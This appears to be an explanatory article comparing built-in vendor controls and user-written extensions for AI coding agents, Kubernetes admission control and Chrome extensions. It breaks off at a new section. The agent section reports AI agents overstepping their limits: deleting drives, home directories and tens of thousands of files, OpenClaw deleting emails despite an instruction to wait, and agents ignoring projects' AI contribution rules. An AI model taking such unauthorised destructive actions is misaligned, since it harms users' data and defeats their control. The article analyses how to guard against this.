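# User-written extensions and built-in controls in AI agent safety

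## Two places to put a safety check on an AI agent

An AI agent is a language model that carries out a task by calling tools, such as a shell (the program that runs typed commands), a file editor or a web browser. The model only produces text. Ordinary software around it, called the agent program, finds the requests for tools in that text, known as tool calls, and either runs or refuses each one. Coding agents such as Claude Code (from Anthropic), Codex (from OpenAI) and Antigravity (from Google) work this way, and so does OpenClaw, an assistant that people run on their own computers.

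A single tool call can do lasting damage. In November 2025 a user reported that Antigravity had run a command that erased the whole D: drive while clearing a project's cache, according to the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1433* (2026). In September 2026 a developer wrote on Reddit that Claude Code had deleted 48,218 files in 103 seconds, according to TechRadar's *48,000 files deleted in 103 seconds*. The agent was rebuilding a test environment when it mistook Windows junctions (pointers to folders stored elsewhere) for real folders and followed them into the live files, according to SC Media UK's *AI coding agent deletes 48,000 files due to mishandled Windows junctions*. Both reports are based on the users' own accounts.

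To stop such a call, a check outside the model has to decide whether it goes through. Some checks are built-in controls, which the vendor writes, ships and updates as part of the product. Others can be user-written extensions, which are code that a user, an organisation or a third party adds through an interface the vendor provides. Products differ in how much they leave to each.

### The path of one tool call

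Suppose a user asks an agent to clean up a software project, and the model writes a call to the shell tool with the command `rm -rf build`. When run, this command deletes the folder `build` and everything in it without asking for confirmation. This example uses Claude Code, and other agent programs differ in the details.

A safety check can act before the model writes anything. According to Anthropic's documentation on permissions, if a user denies the shell tool as a whole, Claude Code removes it from the model's context, so the model gets no information about it. This is thorough, but a coding agent without a shell cannot run a test suite, so most checks act later.

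When the call reaches the agent program, the program first runs any hooks. A hook is a user's script or service that the program runs at a fixed point, in this case before each tool call, and it can refuse the call. Next, the vendor's code enforces the permission rules, which are lines of configuration that determine whether certain tool calls are allowed, denied or need the user's approval. Claude Code checks the deny rules first, then the ask rules, then the allow rules, and applies the first match, so a narrow allow rule cannot make an exception to a broad deny rule. If no rule allows or denies the call, the program may show the command to the user and wait for an answer, or pass it to a classifier, a second model that judges the action.

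Then the command goes to the operating system, where a sandbox can still stop it by limiting which files and network addresses a process can access, whatever command it runs. If the sandbox allows the command, nothing later can prevent the deletion. Hooks can also run after a tool call, but they cannot undo it, as Anthropic notes in its guide to hooks.

The checks along this path use different information. A shell permission rule checks the text of the command. A rule that denies `rm *` stops `rm -rf build`, even inside a longer chain or behind a wrapper such as `timeout 30`. It does not stop a Python script from deleting the folder. Anthropic says that such a rule "isn't a security boundary around the program". The sandbox does restrict the script, because it runs as a child process under the same limits. But a sandbox that lets the agent write anywhere in the project allows it to delete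 the source code as well as a disposable `build` folder.

*Kairos* (2026) proposes a monitor on the boundary between an isolated agent and everything outside it. A boundary monitor covers every channel, whereas monitors at the tool-call layer receive only the actions that the agent declares. But whether an action is authorised often depends on an intent that nobody can specify in advance, so a monitor that can only allow or block an action must err towards blocking legitimate work or letting attacks out.

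### Who writes the check

The contrast between vendor and user hides four arrangements:

- Vendor code with vendor rules. Claude Code contains a fixed list of shell commands that it treats as read-only and normally runs without a prompt, `ls` and `cat` among them. Users cannot edit the list, though they can add a rule that demands a prompt for one of its commands.
- Vendor code with user-written rules. The user writes `Bash(rm *)` into a deny list, and Anthropic's code works out which commands match.
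- Code the user wrote. Hassanzadeh Aliabadi (2026), in *Lessons Outlive Their Failures*, describes a script that inspects every shell command in the author's own repository and blocks destructive ones. The same script guards three different agent programs.
- Code a third party wrote. A plugin, which is a package of extensions that people share and install, can carry hooks. Whoever installs it has chosen a check without writing it, and perhaps without reading it.

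In the second arrangement, the user writes the deny rule and the vendor's code enforces it, so a mistake by either can let a command through. A mistyped pattern affects only the user who wrote it, but a bug in the vendor's matching code affects everyone who wrote a similar rule, even though their settings files look correct. One user report collected in *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) describes deny rules in Claude Code that blocked relative file paths but allowed absolute ones. Another concerns an `echo` command that got past both the allowlist and the permission prompt, a flaw that has its own entry in the public catalogue of software vulnerabilities.

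### Why an instruction in a prompt is none of these

Many people's first safety measure is a written instruction such as "never delete anything without asking me". They type it into the prompt or save it in a file such as CLAUDE.md, which Claude Code loads into the model's context. The model processes the instruction along with the rest of its context, and no code checks the resulting tool calls against it. According to Anthropic, such text shapes what the model attempts but doesn't change what the agent program allows.

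In February 2026, the AI agent OpenClaw began deleting emails from the inbox of Summer Yue, whom Fortune (2026) identifies as Meta's director of superintelligence alignment and safety research. She had told it to suggest emails for deletion and "don't action until I tell you to". This had worked on a small test inbox, but her real inbox was so large that it triggered compaction, a step in which the agent program summarises the conversation to free up space, and the summary left out the instruction. In posts reproduced by the programmer Willison (2026), Yue describes sending messages from her phone to stop the agent, without effect, and then running to the computer.

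A model can also fail to follow an instruction that is still in its context. *A First Look at Coding Agents' Compliance with AI Contribution Rules* (2026) tested four coding agents on open-source projects that publish rules for AI-written contributions. In 347 runs without a reminder, the agents opened the relevant policy file 12 times and never obeyed rules to refuse the work or hand it over. When the prohibition was quoted word for word, only one agent began refusing, and it did so only 10% of the time. The agents followed rules that added a step, such as disclosing the use of AI, much more often.

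Those models are no longer the newest, and there is some evidence on the other side. Hassanzadeh Aliabadi replayed five past failures on Claude Sonnet 5.5, with and without the fix that had followed each. The agent finished four of the tasks, and in three of those four the failure did not happen even without the fix. The evidence is thin, with three runs per condition in one person's repository, but it fits the idea that newer models make fewer of the mistakes people once wrote rules against. Good instructions and better models make bad tool calls rarer, but they don't limit what happens when an agent makes one.

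### How checks fail

A check may give no answer because its script crashes, the service behind it is down, or it can't interpret the input. It fails open if the action then goes ahead, like an electric lock on a fire exit that releases in a power cut so that people can get out. It fails closed if the action is then blocked, like a bank vault that stays shut in a power cut. The right choice depends on whether wrongly allowing the action would do more harm than wrongly blocking it. In Claude Code, a crashed hook lets most actions proceed unless its author has set it to block on failure. When the vendor's own code cannot fully parse a shell command, it asks the user instead of allowing or blocking the command itself.

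Silent rot is slower. A check stops working, through neglect or a change around it, and nothing reports the failure. A smoke alarm with a dead battery looks like a working one, which is why manufacturers added the low-battery chirp. Hassanzadeh Aliabadi suggests how much can build up unnoticed, though in documentation rather than in checks. Of the 118 failures in the study's ledger, 48 were stale statements, and an audit uncovered 35 of those on a single day.

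A check that never worked can also go unnoticed because nothing signals the failure. For example, Claude Code accepts `Grep(docs/**)` as a deny rule, but the rule does not stop the search tool Grep from searching that folder. The user has to write `Read(docs/**)` instead. Claude Code does flag some errors of this kind, and usually shows a warning at startup when a deny rule names an unknown tool.

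Under the tighten-only rule, an extension can refuse what the core would allow, but cannot allow what the core refuses. Claude Code applies this principle to hooks, whose approval does not override a deny rule. It also applies a version of it to settings that come with a downloaded project: restrictions take effect immediately, but permissions take effect only after the user says they trust the folder. One exception involves mods, which are plugins whose functions run inside the agent program's own process. On some machines, a mod can approve a call that a deny rule refuses.

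Tighten-only extensions are safer to install because they can't loosen the other checks, though they may refuse too much. But if a vendor blocks something harmless, the user can't use one to unblock it.

### Three tests from the 1970s

Computer security has an old standard for judging any mechanism of this sort. Irvine, in *The Reference Monitor Concept as a Unifying Principle in Computer Security Education*, traces it to a 1972 report for the US Air Force, which wanted users with different clearances to share one machine. A reference monitor is the part of a system that checks every access against a policy. It has to pass three tests:

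1. It is always invoked, so that no route goes around it.
2. Nobody can tamper with it.
3. It is small enough for people to analyse and test it completely.

The US standards agency NIST includes the same three conditions in a control in its security catalogue, reproduced in CSF Tools' *AC-25*, but none of its standard baselines include that control. Few everyday systems meet all three conditions.

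User-written extensions have most trouble with the first two. A hook runs only where the vendor has provided a place for it and only for the tools its author listed. If the author listed the file-editing tools, the hook doesn't run when the model changes the same file through a shell command. The script is also a file, often on the same machine where the agent edits files, so the agent may be able to change it. Extensions do well on size, because a colleague can read a twenty-line guard script in a few minutes.

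Vendors, by contrast, control the program that every tool call passes through, and they can let an organisation's administrator deploy managed settings that individual users cannot override. But their code is large. To match a deny rule correctly, Claude Code has to split compound commands, strip wrappers and follow symbolic links, and each of these steps can contain a mistake. Until version 2.1.268, a deny rule whose path went through a symbolically linked directory did not apply when the model used the directory's real path. *Agenra* (2026) presents one way to address this problem, a compact core that checks each call against a policy. The core is written in the proof language Lean, and its functions carry proofs.

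### The case for each side

One argument for user-written checks is that users know their own projects. In most projects, `build` holds files that a computer can regenerate in a minute, but in this one it might hold the only signed copies of software that customers have already installed. No vendor can know that or design a built-in control around it. Irvine likewise stresses that the reference monitor is neutral about policy and that organisations have to state their own. Even with *Agenra*'s proofs, the monitor cannot enforce a requirement missing from its policy. Users can also act on the day something goes wrong, without waiting for a release, and they can take their own checks to another vendor's product.

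Vendors can reply that knowing the rule is easier than enforcing it. A user who writes a script to catch `rm -rf` has not thought of `rm -r -f`, `find build -delete`, or the Python script. The vendor sees every code path in its own program, can test them all, and can fix a flaw for everyone with one update. It also receives reports from many users. In July 2026, Thibault Sottiaux of OpenAI described what a handful of reports of deleted files in Codex had in common (quoted in Willison, 2026). The model had tried to redefine `$HOME`, the variable that holds the location of the user's home directory, as a temporary folder, and had then deleted the real home directory by mistake. Hardly any user would have written a check for that beforehand.

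The same statement also offers some support for the other side. The deletions most commonly occurred when Codex was running with full access and without the sandbox and automatic review that the vendor had built.

Much of the disagreement comes down to whether a user's rule will fit into the vendor's language. "Never delete `build`" fits into a deny rule, at least for the obvious commands. "Never delete a release that a customer still uses" needs a lookup in a customer database, and so it needs somebody's code. Five questions help to compare the products that have had to draw this line:

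1. Who wrote the check? The author of the rule and the author of the code that enforces it may be different people.
2. What happens when it fails? It may fail open, fail closed or fall back on asking a person.
3. Who can switch it off? Candidates include the user, an administrator, the vendor, a downloaded project and the agent itself.
4. Who reviews it, both before anyone relies on it and after each change?
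5. How does anyone notice that it has stopped working?

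## Kubernetes: cluster policy in webhooks and in the core

Kubernetes is an open-source system for running software on many machines. The machines, called nodes, form a cluster, and the software runs in pods, which hold one or more containers (packaged programs, isolated from one another). Users usually start programs by sending the cluster's API server a description of what they want, such as five copies of a web server. The API server stores the description in a database called etcd, and other components start or stop pods until the cluster matches it. Every change passes through the API server, so a check there covers changes made by people, scripts and the cluster's own components. Since version 1.0 came out in July 2015, the developers have tried putting that check in their own code, in users' code and in mixtures of the two.

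### From request to storage

Suppose a developer asks the cluster to create a pod. The request goes through five steps:

1. Authentication. The API server establishes who sent the request.
2. Authorisation. It looks up whether that person or program may perform this operation on this kind of object. Most clusters use role-based rules for this, known as RBAC.
3. Mutating admission. Admission controllers, which are components that can change or refuse a request before storage, may edit the object, for example to fill in a missing setting.
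4. Validating admission. Once the edits are over and the API server has confirmed that the object is well formed, further admission controllers accept or refuse it.
5. Storage. The API server writes the object to etcd, and the rest of the cluster acts on it.

The admission steps exist because authorisation is coarse. A pod can be a simple web server or a command prompt with full control of the node underneath, and RBAC treats the two alike (Sable, 2021, *PodSecurityPolicy Deprecation*). Admission controllers examine the settings inside the object. According to *Admission Control in Kubernetes*, they cover requests that create, change or delete objects, plus a few special ones such as connecting to a pod. They don't cover reads, so no admission policy can stop an authorised user from reading a stored password.

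Many admission controllers are compiled into the API server. An administrator can turn them on or off but cannot rewrite them. Two of them exist mainly to call webhooks, which are separate services that users run. One calls webhooks during the mutating step and the other during the validating step. The API server sends the webhook the new object, the old version if there is one, the operation, and the requester's name and groups. The webhook can run any code before it returns true to allow the request or false to refuse it, and a mutating webhook can also return a list of edits. Kubernetes' *Dynamic Admission Control* gives an example in which a webhook refuses a request because it is Tuesday and the requester's name starts with A.

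Validating webhooks follow the tighten-only rule. Any one of them can reject a request, but none can let through a request that failed authorisation, because the API server never sends them such requests. Mutating webhooks can loosen a setting as well as tighten it. Another webhook may also edit the object after a mutating webhook has processed it, so Kubernetes recommends enforcing policy with validating webhooks, which receive the object in its final state.

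### When a webhook gives no answer

The API server calls a webhook over a network, so the webhook will eventually be down, overloaded or unreachable. The `failurePolicy` field in the webhook's configuration determines what happens then. With `Fail`, the API server refuses the request, so the check fails closed. With `Ignore`, the request continues without the check, so it fails open. The field has no effect when the webhook answers, so a refusal stops the request under either value. The default is now `Fail`, although an early version of the interface defaulted to `Ignore`.

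If a webhook doesn't answer within the time limit, the API server treats the call as failed. The limit is ten seconds by default and can be set anywhere from one to thirty seconds. Kubernetes encourages short limits because every matching request has to wait for the webhook, but a shorter limit causes more slow answers to count as failures.

If, for example, a cluster handles 50,000 writes a day that match a webhook's rules, and the webhook answers 99.9% of them in time, 50 writes a day don't get a timely answer. The API server lets those writes through unchecked under `Ignore` and refuses them under `Fail`, even though nearly all of them are harmless.

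Neither figure is alarming if failures are scattered at random. If one write in a thousand breaks the policy, 50 unchecked writes a day let a violation through about once every twenty days. Most of the refused writes would succeed a moment later, because Kubernetes components generally try again after an error. But failures often happen together. With an even flow of writes, the same 99.9% could mean a single outage of 86 seconds a day in which every write fails, including retries. An attacker who can overwhelm the webhook with requests can also cause a failure, and then send the write that the policy forbids.

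Kubernetes' *Securing Admission Controllers* recommends failing closed for this reason, but calls it a trade-off that depends on the threats the cluster faces. As a compromise, it suggests that critical checks fail closed and the rest fail open. Having fewer webhooks fail closed also reduces the number of refused writes. A cluster running five independent webhooks under `Fail`, each answering 99.9% of the time, would refuse about 250 of the 50,000 writes.

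### Gatekeeper's choice

Gatekeeper is a webhook built on the policy engine Open Policy Agent. It evaluates requests against policies that users write. Its `failurePolicy` is `Ignore` by default, as is that of the webhook for KEDA, an add-on that scales workloads in response to events.

Open Policy Agent's *Failing Closed* describes the risks of switching Gatekeeper to `Fail`. By default, the API server calls Gatekeeper for all kinds of requests, so the control plane would be only as available as Gatekeeper. Gatekeeper also runs as pods inside the cluster it protects, so deleting every node would remove those pods too. The administrator then couldn't add a new node, because the API server would need an answer from Gatekeeper before accepting the request, and Gatekeeper would have no node to run on.

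The way out is to delete the webhook's configuration. Kubernetes never calls webhooks for changes to webhook configurations, so this should always be possible. The deletion may not last, though, if an automated process in the cluster restores missing configurations.

Under `Ignore`, Gatekeeper's audit serves as the backstop. It checks objects already in the cluster against the same policies and reports violations, so a bad pod admitted during an outage should turn up later. This works reasonably well for objects that remain in the cluster, provided someone reads the report. It works less well for a pod that did its damage and exited before the next audit, and not at all for a forbidden deletion, which leaves no object to check.

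### A cluster that could not finish its own upgrade

The loop that Gatekeeper's maintainers describe is hypothetical, but the consultancy Jetstack experienced something similar. In *How a simple admission webhook lead to a cluster outage*, Egan describes an upgrade of a development cluster shared by many teams on Google's managed Kubernetes service. Jetstack had added an Open Policy Agent webhook to enforce some custom rules. The same upgrade had succeeded on another cluster earlier that day.

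Google's service upgraded the first of the cluster's several API servers without trouble. When the second one started, it tried to update a small configuration object in `kube-system`, the namespace (a named division of the cluster) that holds Kubernetes' own components. The API server sent this update to the webhook for a decision, but the webhook was not responding and the update timed out. The new API server needed the update to pass its health check, so it kept crashing and restarting, and the upgrade stopped.

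Up to this point developers could not deploy, but their running applications were unaffected. Then a second safety feature, Google's automatic node repair, took down every team's service. The API servers were available only intermittently, so the nodes could not report that they were healthy. Automatic repair treats a node that has not reported for about ten minutes as broken, and it began destroying and recreating all of them in a loop. With help from Google support, Jetstack traced the failure to the webhook, deleted its configuration during a moment when the API worked, and recovered the cluster.

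Egan does not give the webhook's `failurePolicy`. Under `Fail`, the API server would have refused the update, which fits Egan's account, but a long wait under `Ignore` could also have delayed the update until it timed out. Either way, the outage shows the harm a fail-closed check can do when it applies to operations a cluster needs for its own recovery. Jetstack did not even want to check the object that started the outage, since its policy concerned only two kinds of object, both related to network traffic.

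Jetstack afterwards limited the webhook to those two kinds and to namespaces where development teams had access. Jetstack also added a probe that restarts the policy engine when it stops responding. Egan thinks an alert on the API server's response times might also have revealed the problem earlier, because the webhook had probably slowed every write since it was installed.

### Requests that never reach the webhook

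The usual way to limit the disruption `Fail` can cause is to narrow the webhook's scope, as Jetstack did. The configuration lists the operations and kinds of object to check. It can also select namespaces by their labels, short tags that users attach to objects, to exempt `kube-system` or any other namespace the cluster depends on.

Choosing the exemptions is hard. Nodes do not belong to any namespace, so exempting `kube-system` does not exempt requests to add them. Some ordinary-looking objects are also critical. Open Policy Agent's maintainers give the example of ConfigMaps, which normally hold settings but which some Kubernetes components also use as locks when they elect a leader. The maintainers offer no general list because the dependencies differ between clusters.

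Exemptions also give people a way around the check. If a webhook selects objects by label, users can avoid it by changing the labels on their own objects, so Kubernetes advises using that selector only for optional checks. If the webhook selects by namespace label instead, anyone who can label a namespace can exempt it. Gatekeeper therefore registers a second webhook that restricts the use of the label that exempts a namespace from the first.

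A less visible gap arises because Kubernetes can offer the same kind of object through more than one version of its API. A webhook might list Deployments, which describe sets of identical pods, under `apps/v1`, while an old script creates one through `extensions/v1beta1`. If the webhook's `matchPolicy` field is set to `Exact`, the API server does not call the webhook, and the Deployment goes in unchecked. If it is set to `Equivalent`, the default, the API server converts the object to the version the webhook listed and sends it to the webhook.

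`matchPolicy: Equivalent` covers only versions that the API server still offers. Kubernetes 1.16 removed the `extensions/v1beta1` version of Deployments, and everybody now creates them through `apps/v1`. A webhook that listed only the old version has intercepted no Deployments since. The failure is silent because the webhook is still running and its configuration is valid. `failurePolicy: Fail` has no effect because it applies only when a call to the webhook fails, and the API server no longer calls this one.

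The API server publishes two counters that help. One counts webhook refusals, separating real refusals from those caused by errors, and the other counts requests that went through because a webhook failed open. Neither counter changes when a rule stops matching requests. To detect that, somebody has to send a request that the policy should refuse and check whether it does. Kubernetes therefore tells administrators to reassess their rules with each new release.

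### PodSecurityPolicy, a built-in control that Kubernetes withdrew

For several years Kubernetes also had a built-in way to restrict pods, called PodSecurityPolicy, which didn't require administrators to maintain a webhook. It began as a cut-down version of a feature in OpenShift, Red Hat's Kubernetes product. Its developers merged it in February 2016 after nine months of discussion, and Kubernetes 1.3 included the admission controller that enforced it. Kubernetes supplied the code, but administrators wrote the policies about what a pod could do, such as whether it could run with full control of its node. They then used RBAC to determine who could use which policy.

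The feature never reached stable status. Kubernetes deprecated it in version 1.21, in April 2021, and removed it in version 1.25, in August 2022. Sable wrote in the deprecation announcement that the feature had serious usability problems that the developers could not fix without breaking changes.

Permissions were the most confusing part. The controller admitted a pod if either the person creating it or the account the pod ran under was allowed to use a suitable policy. Administrators easily granted more access than they meant to, and had trouble finding out which policy applied to a given pod. The controller could also edit pods to fill in defaults, but only for some settings, and it was not obvious when it would do so.

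The controller also failed closed, which is sensible in a security control but contributed to this one's removal. If an administrator turned it on before writing any policies, it refused every pod. It had no audit mode, so the administrator of a running cluster could not find out in advance what a policy would break. Kubernetes therefore could not turn it on by default. According to Kubernetes' *PodSecurityPolicy* (2022), because the controller was opt-in, it was tested too little and often broke when other features changed.

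The developers also could not keep up with requests. *KEP-3488* (2022), a design proposal for a later Kubernetes feature, recounts that users wanted policy to cover more and more settings, and that each addition had to wait for a Kubernetes release. Vendors of any built-in control face the same difficulty when their users' needs differ.

#### What replaced it

Experience had shown that most users cared about only two or three policies. The successor, Pod Security Admission, offers exactly three, and users cannot edit them:

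- Privileged puts no restrictions on pods.
- Baseline blocks the riskiest settings but accepts a pod with default configuration.
- Restricted requires current good practice for hardening pods.

Pod Security Admission is built into Kubernetes, needs no separate service, and became stable in the same release that removed PodSecurityPolicy. An administrator chooses a security level by labelling a namespace, and can have the API server warn about violations or log them before enforcing that level.

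Pod Security Admission also does less than PodSecurityPolicy did. It does not edit pods, and it cannot apply different rules to two pods in one namespace, as TechTarget's *Kubernetes security reaches maturity milestone with v1.25* noted. Kubernetes' *Mapping PodSecurityPolicies to Pod Security Standards* goes through the old settings field by field and marks some of them "No opinion", meaning that all three policies accept any value. Users who relied on those settings needed another way to enforce them, which in 2022 was generally a webhook. Sable pointed people with elaborate policies to K-Rail, Kyverno and Gatekeeper, all of them external admission controllers. Giant Swarm, a company that runs clusters for customers, rebuilt its pod policies in Kyverno. After the built-in control was removed, users like these again had to choose between `Fail` and `Ignore`.

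AWS's *Amazon EKS and Amazon EKS Distro now support Kubernetes version 1.25* (2023) told customers to migrate from PodSecurityPolicy before upgrading, and Google Cloud's *PodSecurityPolicy deprecation* required customers to disable the feature before they upgraded. Teleport, which sells software for controlling access to servers, had shipped its own PodSecurityPolicies with its installation packages. Those packages do not manage namespace labels, so each customer had to add the new labels by hand.

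The guide *Kubernetes Pod Security Standards* warns that a namespace without the new labels has no pod security enforcement. This reverses the old controller's default, which was to refuse every pod when it had no policy. An administrator who removed the old policies and upgraded without adding the labels would have had a cluster that ran normally with nothing restricting its pods.

The withdrawal of PodSecurityPolicy was orderly, with sixteen months' notice, a replacement and migration guides. Even so, users could keep it only by staying on an old version of Kubernetes, which would eventually stop receiving security fixes. Users with their own webhook have to maintain it, but nobody else can discontinue it.

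### ValidatingAdmissionPolicy: the user's rule, evaluated by the API server

Four months after the removal, Kubernetes (2022) introduced an early version of ValidatingAdmissionPolicy, which combines parts of both approaches. Users write their own rules, as they would for a webhook, but the rules are declarative, meaning that users state them as data and the API server evaluates them with its own code. Chrome's developers moved browser extensions in the same direction, and several policy languages for agents also work this way.

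Users write the rules in the Common Expression Language (CEL), which Google developed for security and policy uses. Each rule is an expression that evaluates to true or false. For example, an administrator can limit a Deployment to five copies by writing `object.spec.replicas <= 5`, where `object` is whatever the request would create or change. If someone asks for six copies, the expression is false and the API server refuses the request.

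The policy has no effect until a second object, a binding, puts it into force for some or all of the cluster. A binding can also point to parameters, so one policy can allow 3 copies in test namespaces and 100 everywhere else. The binding also sets the response to a violation, which can be a refusal, a warning to the requester or an entry in the audit log. An administrator can start with warnings and switch to refusals once the warnings stop, an option that PodSecurityPolicy lacked.

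#### The failures it removes

The API server evaluates these policies itself, so there is no separate service that could crash, time out, lose its network connection or have its certificate expire. Nobody has to build, host and update a webhook program. This also removes the circular dependency, because the API server can evaluate an expression without a running pod. The Kubernetes project gives this as a main reason for the design. It argues that webhooks force administrators to choose between a less available cluster and a less reliable policy, and that in-process evaluation makes failing closed "far safer".

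In the worked example, nearly all of the 50 daily writes that got no answer would get one. Some failures remain, and ValidatingAdmissionPolicy has its own `failurePolicy` field, which also defaults to `Fail`. It applies when an expression produces an error or the policy is misconfigured.

Kubernetes' *Validating Admission Policy* gives an example of such an error, in which an author writes `object.replicas > 1` instead of `object.spec.replicas > 1`. The API server rejects policies with syntax errors, but this expression is valid CEL that names a nonexistent field. A type checker records a warning in the policy's status, but the policy still takes effect. Under `Fail`, it should then refuse every Deployment it applies to, and people will soon complain. Under `Ignore`, it lets them all through, and the only sign of the error is a warning that the author may never read. The type checker also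 skips rules that use wildcards and object types that users have added to Kubernetes.

A rule that is correct when written can also become incomplete later. A policy against privileged containers has to check a pod's main list of containers and a separate list of those that run at startup. Kubernetes later added a third list, for temporary debugging containers. A policy written before that addition would still check the first two lists but ignore the third, with no error or warning. The designers of ValidatingAdmissionPolicy list this field among the problems that version changes create for rule authors. Rules therefore still need review even when the engine that runs them is part of the core.

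#### What it cannot express

An expression can use the new object, the old object, details of the request and the requester, the namespace, the binding's parameters and the requester's permissions. It cannot contact any other system, and the Kubernetes project does not expect that to change. A rule that accepts a container image only if an outside service approves it still needs a webhook, as would the previous section's rule about releases that customers still use.

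An expression also cannot search the rest of the cluster, for example to check that no other team has already claimed a web address. The feature examines only incoming requests. The developers deliberately left auditing existing objects to outside frameworks, so Gatekeeper's audit remains useful even in a cluster where the API server enforces most of the rules.

The developers said they wanted ValidatingAdmissionPolicy, which became stable in version 1.30, to cover the vast majority of validating webhooks and leave the rest alone. Its mutating counterpart, MutatingAdmissionPolicy, lets users write edits to objects in CEL and became stable in version 1.36 in April 2026. In the release notes, Kubernetes (2026) presents it as a full replacement for outside infrastructure in "many common use cases". As of late 2026, then, an administrator can do most routine checks and edits without running a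 webhook.

### Policies that an administrator cannot delete

Webhooks and CEL policies shared a weakness. Their configurations are objects in the cluster that Kubernetes exempts from admission checks, so anyone with sufficient permissions can delete a security policy, and no admission policy can prevent it. The exemption lets administrators rescue a cluster like Jetstack's, since a webhook able to block changes to its own configuration could lock everybody out. There is also a gap at startup between when the API server begins to accept requests and when the policies become active, and it can be long after a restore from backup.

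Version 1.36 added an experimental feature that closes both holes, and version 1.37 moved it to beta in August 2026 (Kubernetes, 2026, release notes). Administrators can put policies in files on the API server's disk. The API server loads them before it serves its first request, and nobody can remove them through the API (Kubernetes, 2026, *Admission Policies That Can't Be Deleted*). Unlike ordinary policies, they can also cover policy objects, so an administrator can forbid the deletion of every policy with a certain label. Someone with access to the disk can correct a faulty file there, so a bad rule does not block its own repair.

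If a file is invalid at startup, the API server does not start. If someone introduces an error while the server is running, the server logs the problem and keeps using the last valid version. Neither `Fail` nor `Ignore` offers a similar fallback, which is possible here because the server still has a valid copy of the rules.

These policies must work before any cluster data is available, so they cannot use parameters stored in the cluster, and a webhook defined in a file must have a fixed web address. A cluster with several API servers needs the same files on each one. Kubernetes does not synchronise them, but it publishes a fingerprint of each server's files in its metrics so that administrators can notice when they differ. Whoever controls the servers' disks now has the power to switch a policy off. On a managed service such as the one Jetstack used, that is normally the provider, so customers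 can use the feature only if the provider offers it.

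## Chrome's Manifest V3: replacing extension code with declared rules

A browser extension is a program that a user adds to a browser, for example to block advertisements or fill in passwords. Chrome users normally install extensions from the Chrome Web Store, where Google reviews them before publishing them. Every extension includes a manifest, a file that lists its components and the permissions it needs. The manifest's version determines which Chrome functions the extension can use.

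Under Manifest V2, Chrome extensions could run their own code to evaluate network requests. Manifest V3 replaced that code with rules that extensions declare and Chrome evaluates. Google withdrew the old method from nearly everyone, whereas Kubernetes kept webhooks for anyone who still needed them when it added declarative rules.

The move took almost eight years. Google announced it in late 2018 and closed the store to new public V2 extensions in January 2022. According to Google's *Manifest V2 support timeline*, Chrome disabled V2 extensions for ordinary users by July 2025, and the store's deadline for removing the last of them was 31 August 2026. One of these was uBlock Origin, an ad blocker with more than 34 million Chrome users in August 2024 (Lukic and Papadopoulos, 2026, *Privacy vs. Profit*). Its final stable release for Chrome came out days before the deadline (Keverenge, 2026, *Chrome's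 ad-blocking champion gets one last update before the curtain falls*).

### A verdict on every request

A browser sends many requests to open a news site. Some fetch text and pictures, and others fetch advertisements or trackers, scripts that record what people do across websites. An ad blocker compares the address of each request with filter lists, sets of patterns that volunteers and companies maintain. EasyList, the starting point for many blockers, has more than 60,000 rules.

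Under Manifest V2, blockers used a function called blocking webRequest. Suppose a page asks for a script from `ads.example`:

1. Chrome holds the request and sends its details to the extension.
2. The extension's code runs. It usually checks the address against its filter lists, but it can do any other computation too.
3. The code returns a verdict. `{ cancel: true }` stops the request, and other answers redirect it or change its headers (the technical details that accompany a request).
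4. Chrome carries out the verdict.

Kubernetes webhooks and agent hooks work in much the same way: the core program pauses an action while somebody else's code decides.

With this method, Chrome passed extensions everything in a request, which could include personal photos or emails, according to Chromium Blog's *Web Request and Declarative Net Request* (2019). The method was also not fully reliable, because if two extensions tried to change the same request, the browser ignored one without notifying it, according to Ctrl.blog's *Chrome is right to remove the webRequest extension API*.

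### Rules that Chrome applies itself

Manifest V3 replaces blocking webRequest with declarativeNetRequest. The extension gives Chrome a set of rules in advance, and Chrome's own code applies them to each request. A rule to block the script in the example would have the condition `||ads.example/`, the resource type `script` and the action `block`. The extension doesn't receive the request and doesn't have to be running.

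Google's *browser.declarativeNetRequest* specifies which rule applies when rules conflict. Within one extension, Chrome applies the rule with the highest priority, and an allow rule overrides a block rule of equal priority. Between extensions, block rules override redirects, and redirects override allow rules. One extension therefore can't unblock what another has blocked, which is similar to the tighten-only rule.

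Chrome limits the number of rules because loading and evaluating them takes time. These are the current limits for each extension:

| Type of rule | How the extension supplies it | Limit |
|---|---|---|
| Static | In its package, with each new version | At least 30,000 enabled rules; 100 rulesets, of which 50 can be enabled at once |
| Dynamic | While it runs; Chrome keeps the rules after a restart | 30,000, of which 5,000 can be "unsafe" |
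| Session | While it runs; Chrome discards the rules when it closes | 5,000 |

Each type can include at most 1,000 rules that use regular expressions, a more flexible kind of text pattern. Each extension is guaranteed at least 30,000 static rules, although Lukic and Papadopoulos describe that number as a maximum. An extension can exceed it by drawing on a pool that all the user's extensions share.

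"Unsafe" rules redirect requests or change headers. Google explains in *Improvements to content filtering in Manifest V3* that it allows fewer of them because an extension could add one after review and use it for phishing or data theft. Few filters need unsafe rules. According to Google's *Content filtering*, 98–99% of the rules in EasyList are safe.

Because Chrome evaluates the rules itself, a slow extension can't hold up a request. Developers can still write faulty rules, as they can with Kubernetes' ValidatingAdmissionPolicy. Chrome ignores an invalid static rule in a published extension, and shows the error only when somebody loads the unpacked extension for testing. A valid rule can also match more addresses than intended. The pattern `google.com` matches any address that contains that text, including `https://example.com/?param=google.com`.

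The browser also has to parse rule files written by strangers, and a bug in the parser could be serious because the main browser process has wide privileges. Chromium, the open-source project behind Chrome, therefore parses the static rules of published extensions in a sandboxed process.

### The code that Google reviews is the code that runs

Manifest V3 also bans remotely hosted code, meaning code that an extension loads from outside its own files. Under V2, an extension could fetch a script from any web address and run it. A developer could submit a harmless weather extension, wait for Google to approve it, and then replace the script on the server with one that copied the user's emails, without submitting a new version for review. A reply in the developer forum thread *Serious Issues with MV3 Restrictions* gives this kind of abuse as the reason for the ban.

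Under V3, users run only the code in the extension's package, so the developer can't change it after approval without releasing a new version. A reviewer can still misunderstand the code.

Extensions may still download data, such as settings or filter lists, and use it to turn an existing feature on or off. A developer could exploit this by building a small interpreter into the extension and downloading a program as "data". Google's *Troubleshooting Chrome Web Store violations* lists interpreters for complex remote commands as a violation. Reviewers have to judge what counts as complex, since even a filter list is a set of instructions that an extension follows.

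Google's *Deal with remote hosted code violations* lists a few exceptions. Extensions designed to run small scripts that the user supplies can do so once the user turns on developer mode. An extension can also run remote code through Chrome's debugger, but Chrome then shows a warning bar, and closing the bar ends the session. Google made no exception for its own Firebase login library, which had caused some developers' extensions to break the rule.

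### Google's other reasons: privacy and speed

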